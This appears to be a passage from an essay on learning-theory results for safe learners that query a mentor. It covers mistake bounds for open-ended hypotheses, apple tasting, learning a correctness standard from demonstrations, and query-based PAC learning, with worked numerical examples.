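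The learner also predicts a set of outcomes, and it can make two kinds of mistake. A prediction is overconfident if it leaves out the outcome that occurs, and underconfident if it includes an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out. In a safety application, an overconfident learner could rule out harm that then occurs, while an underconfident one would often be needlessly cautious.

Kosoy proves that the lowest possible limit on mistakes over T rounds grows in one of three ways, depending on the hypothesis class:

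- It stays below a constant.
- It grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors.
- It equals T, so the learner can be wrong every time.

Over a million rounds, a limit of √T is about 1,000 mistakes.

The constant here can be as high as the number of hypotheses minus one, whereas in ordinary online learning it is at most log₂ of the number of hypotheses. Suppose a building has 1,024 doors, and each hypothesis says that one door always opens, while any other door may or may not open. The adversary repeatedly presents the same door. If the learner predicts that it will open, the adversary keeps it shut, and the learner has made a mistake that eliminates only one hypothesis. If the learner allows for both outcomes, the door opens. This was an underconfident mistake if that door is the one that always opens, but the learner can't tell, because every hypothesis allows the door to open. Over about a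 million rounds, the adversary can force 1,023 mistakes.

For long runs, Kosoy also gives a limit on mistakes that grows only as the square root of description length. With k hypotheses, l possible outcomes and T rounds, the limit is of order l√(T log k). For hypotheses of 1,000 bits, two outcomes and a million rounds, this is about 63,000 mistakes, ignoring the constant. For hypotheses of a billion bits, the limit is vacuous for runs shorter than about 4 billion rounds, because it exceeds the number of rounds.

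These bounds limit the mistakes of a learner that sees the outcome of every round without asking. They don't limit how often a learner would ask a mentor if it asked whenever it predicted that harm was possible, because harm may remain possible forever under the true hypothesis. They also count both kinds of mistake together, so all of the permitted mistakes could be overconfident. Kosoy still assumes that the class contains a true hypothesis, and reports that the usual methods for dropping this assumption don't seem to work.

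A closely related problem, apple tasting, allows exceptions. The learner learns the correct label only when it predicts 1. Suppose 1 means that a batch of medicine is contaminated. If the learner predicts 1, it holds the batch back and the mentor tests it, which counts as a query. Otherwise it releases the batch and gets no feedback. Kosoy shows that every apple-tasting class has the same optimal mistake bound as a corresponding class of open-ended hypotheses.

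*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves a limit of order √(T(k + L log T)) on mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension and k is now the number of rounds in which the best hypothesis is wrong. The learner doesn't need to know k. With L = 1 and a million batches, the limit is about 3,700 mistakes for k = 0 and 10,700 for k = 100, ignoring constants. The limit on mistakes also limits queries, since every query either finds a contaminated batch or is a mistake. But the learner may make some of these mistakes by releasing contaminated batches.

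### Learning the standard instead of the demonstrator

A mentor often has many acceptable options, and an imitator may spend most of its questions learning which ones the mentor prefers. In Cohen and colleagues' restaurant test, the imitator had to learn how often the mentor recommended a place with a photogenic setting. A learner that only has to avoid harm needs to know which actions are acceptable.

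Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) make this change in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. Their learner sees one correct answer to each training question and then has to answer new questions. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator's policy comes from a limited class. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the standard of correctness comes from a limited class, and they allow the demonstrator to choose among correct answers in any way.

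The second class can be far smaller. With 1,000 questions and ten correct answers to each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer every question correctly, so describing one demonstrator's choices takes about 3,300 bits. If there are only 1,024 possible standards, describing the right one takes ten bits.

Correct answers alone never refute a standard that is too lax, since a standard that accepts everything fits every demonstration. Joshi and colleagues prove that the usual way to train language models on demonstrations, which maximizes the probability of the demonstrated answers, can fail here. The following method shows how a learner can still succeed if every answer is either right or wrong. It begins with equal weight on all standards and repeats these steps:

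1. It picks the answer that the greatest total weight of standards accepts.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer and eliminates every standard that rejects it.
3. It doubles the weight of every remaining standard that rejects the learner's own answer.

The total weight never rises. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds. The true standard is never eliminated, and its weight doubles whenever the learner's answer is wrong. With 1,024 standards, the learner can therefore be wrong at most ten times, even though nobody tells it when it is wrong. The standard that accepts everything never gains weight.

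Joshi and colleagues' main theorem bounds the number of demonstrations a learner needs. If the demonstrator is always right, that number is on the order of log|R|/ε, where |R| is the number of possible standards and ε is the permitted share of wrong answers. For 1,024 standards and ε = 1%, this is about 700. For standards that take a billion bits to describe, it is about 70 billion, and many of those demonstrations would have to come from existing text. The theorem doesn't bound the number of questions, because the learner never decides when to ask.

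*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses queries. For each training question, the learner picks one of the possible answers at random and asks whether it is correct. A wrong answer eliminates every candidate rule that would have given it. With ten possible answers, each query has a 1 in 10 chance of testing any given rule. If one of 1,024 rules is always right, about 9,900 queries are enough to eliminate every rule that is wrong on more than 1% of questions, with a 5% chance of failure. A mentor could answer them in a little over two hours. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, but a rule that is wrong in one rare and dangerous case can remain after all of them.
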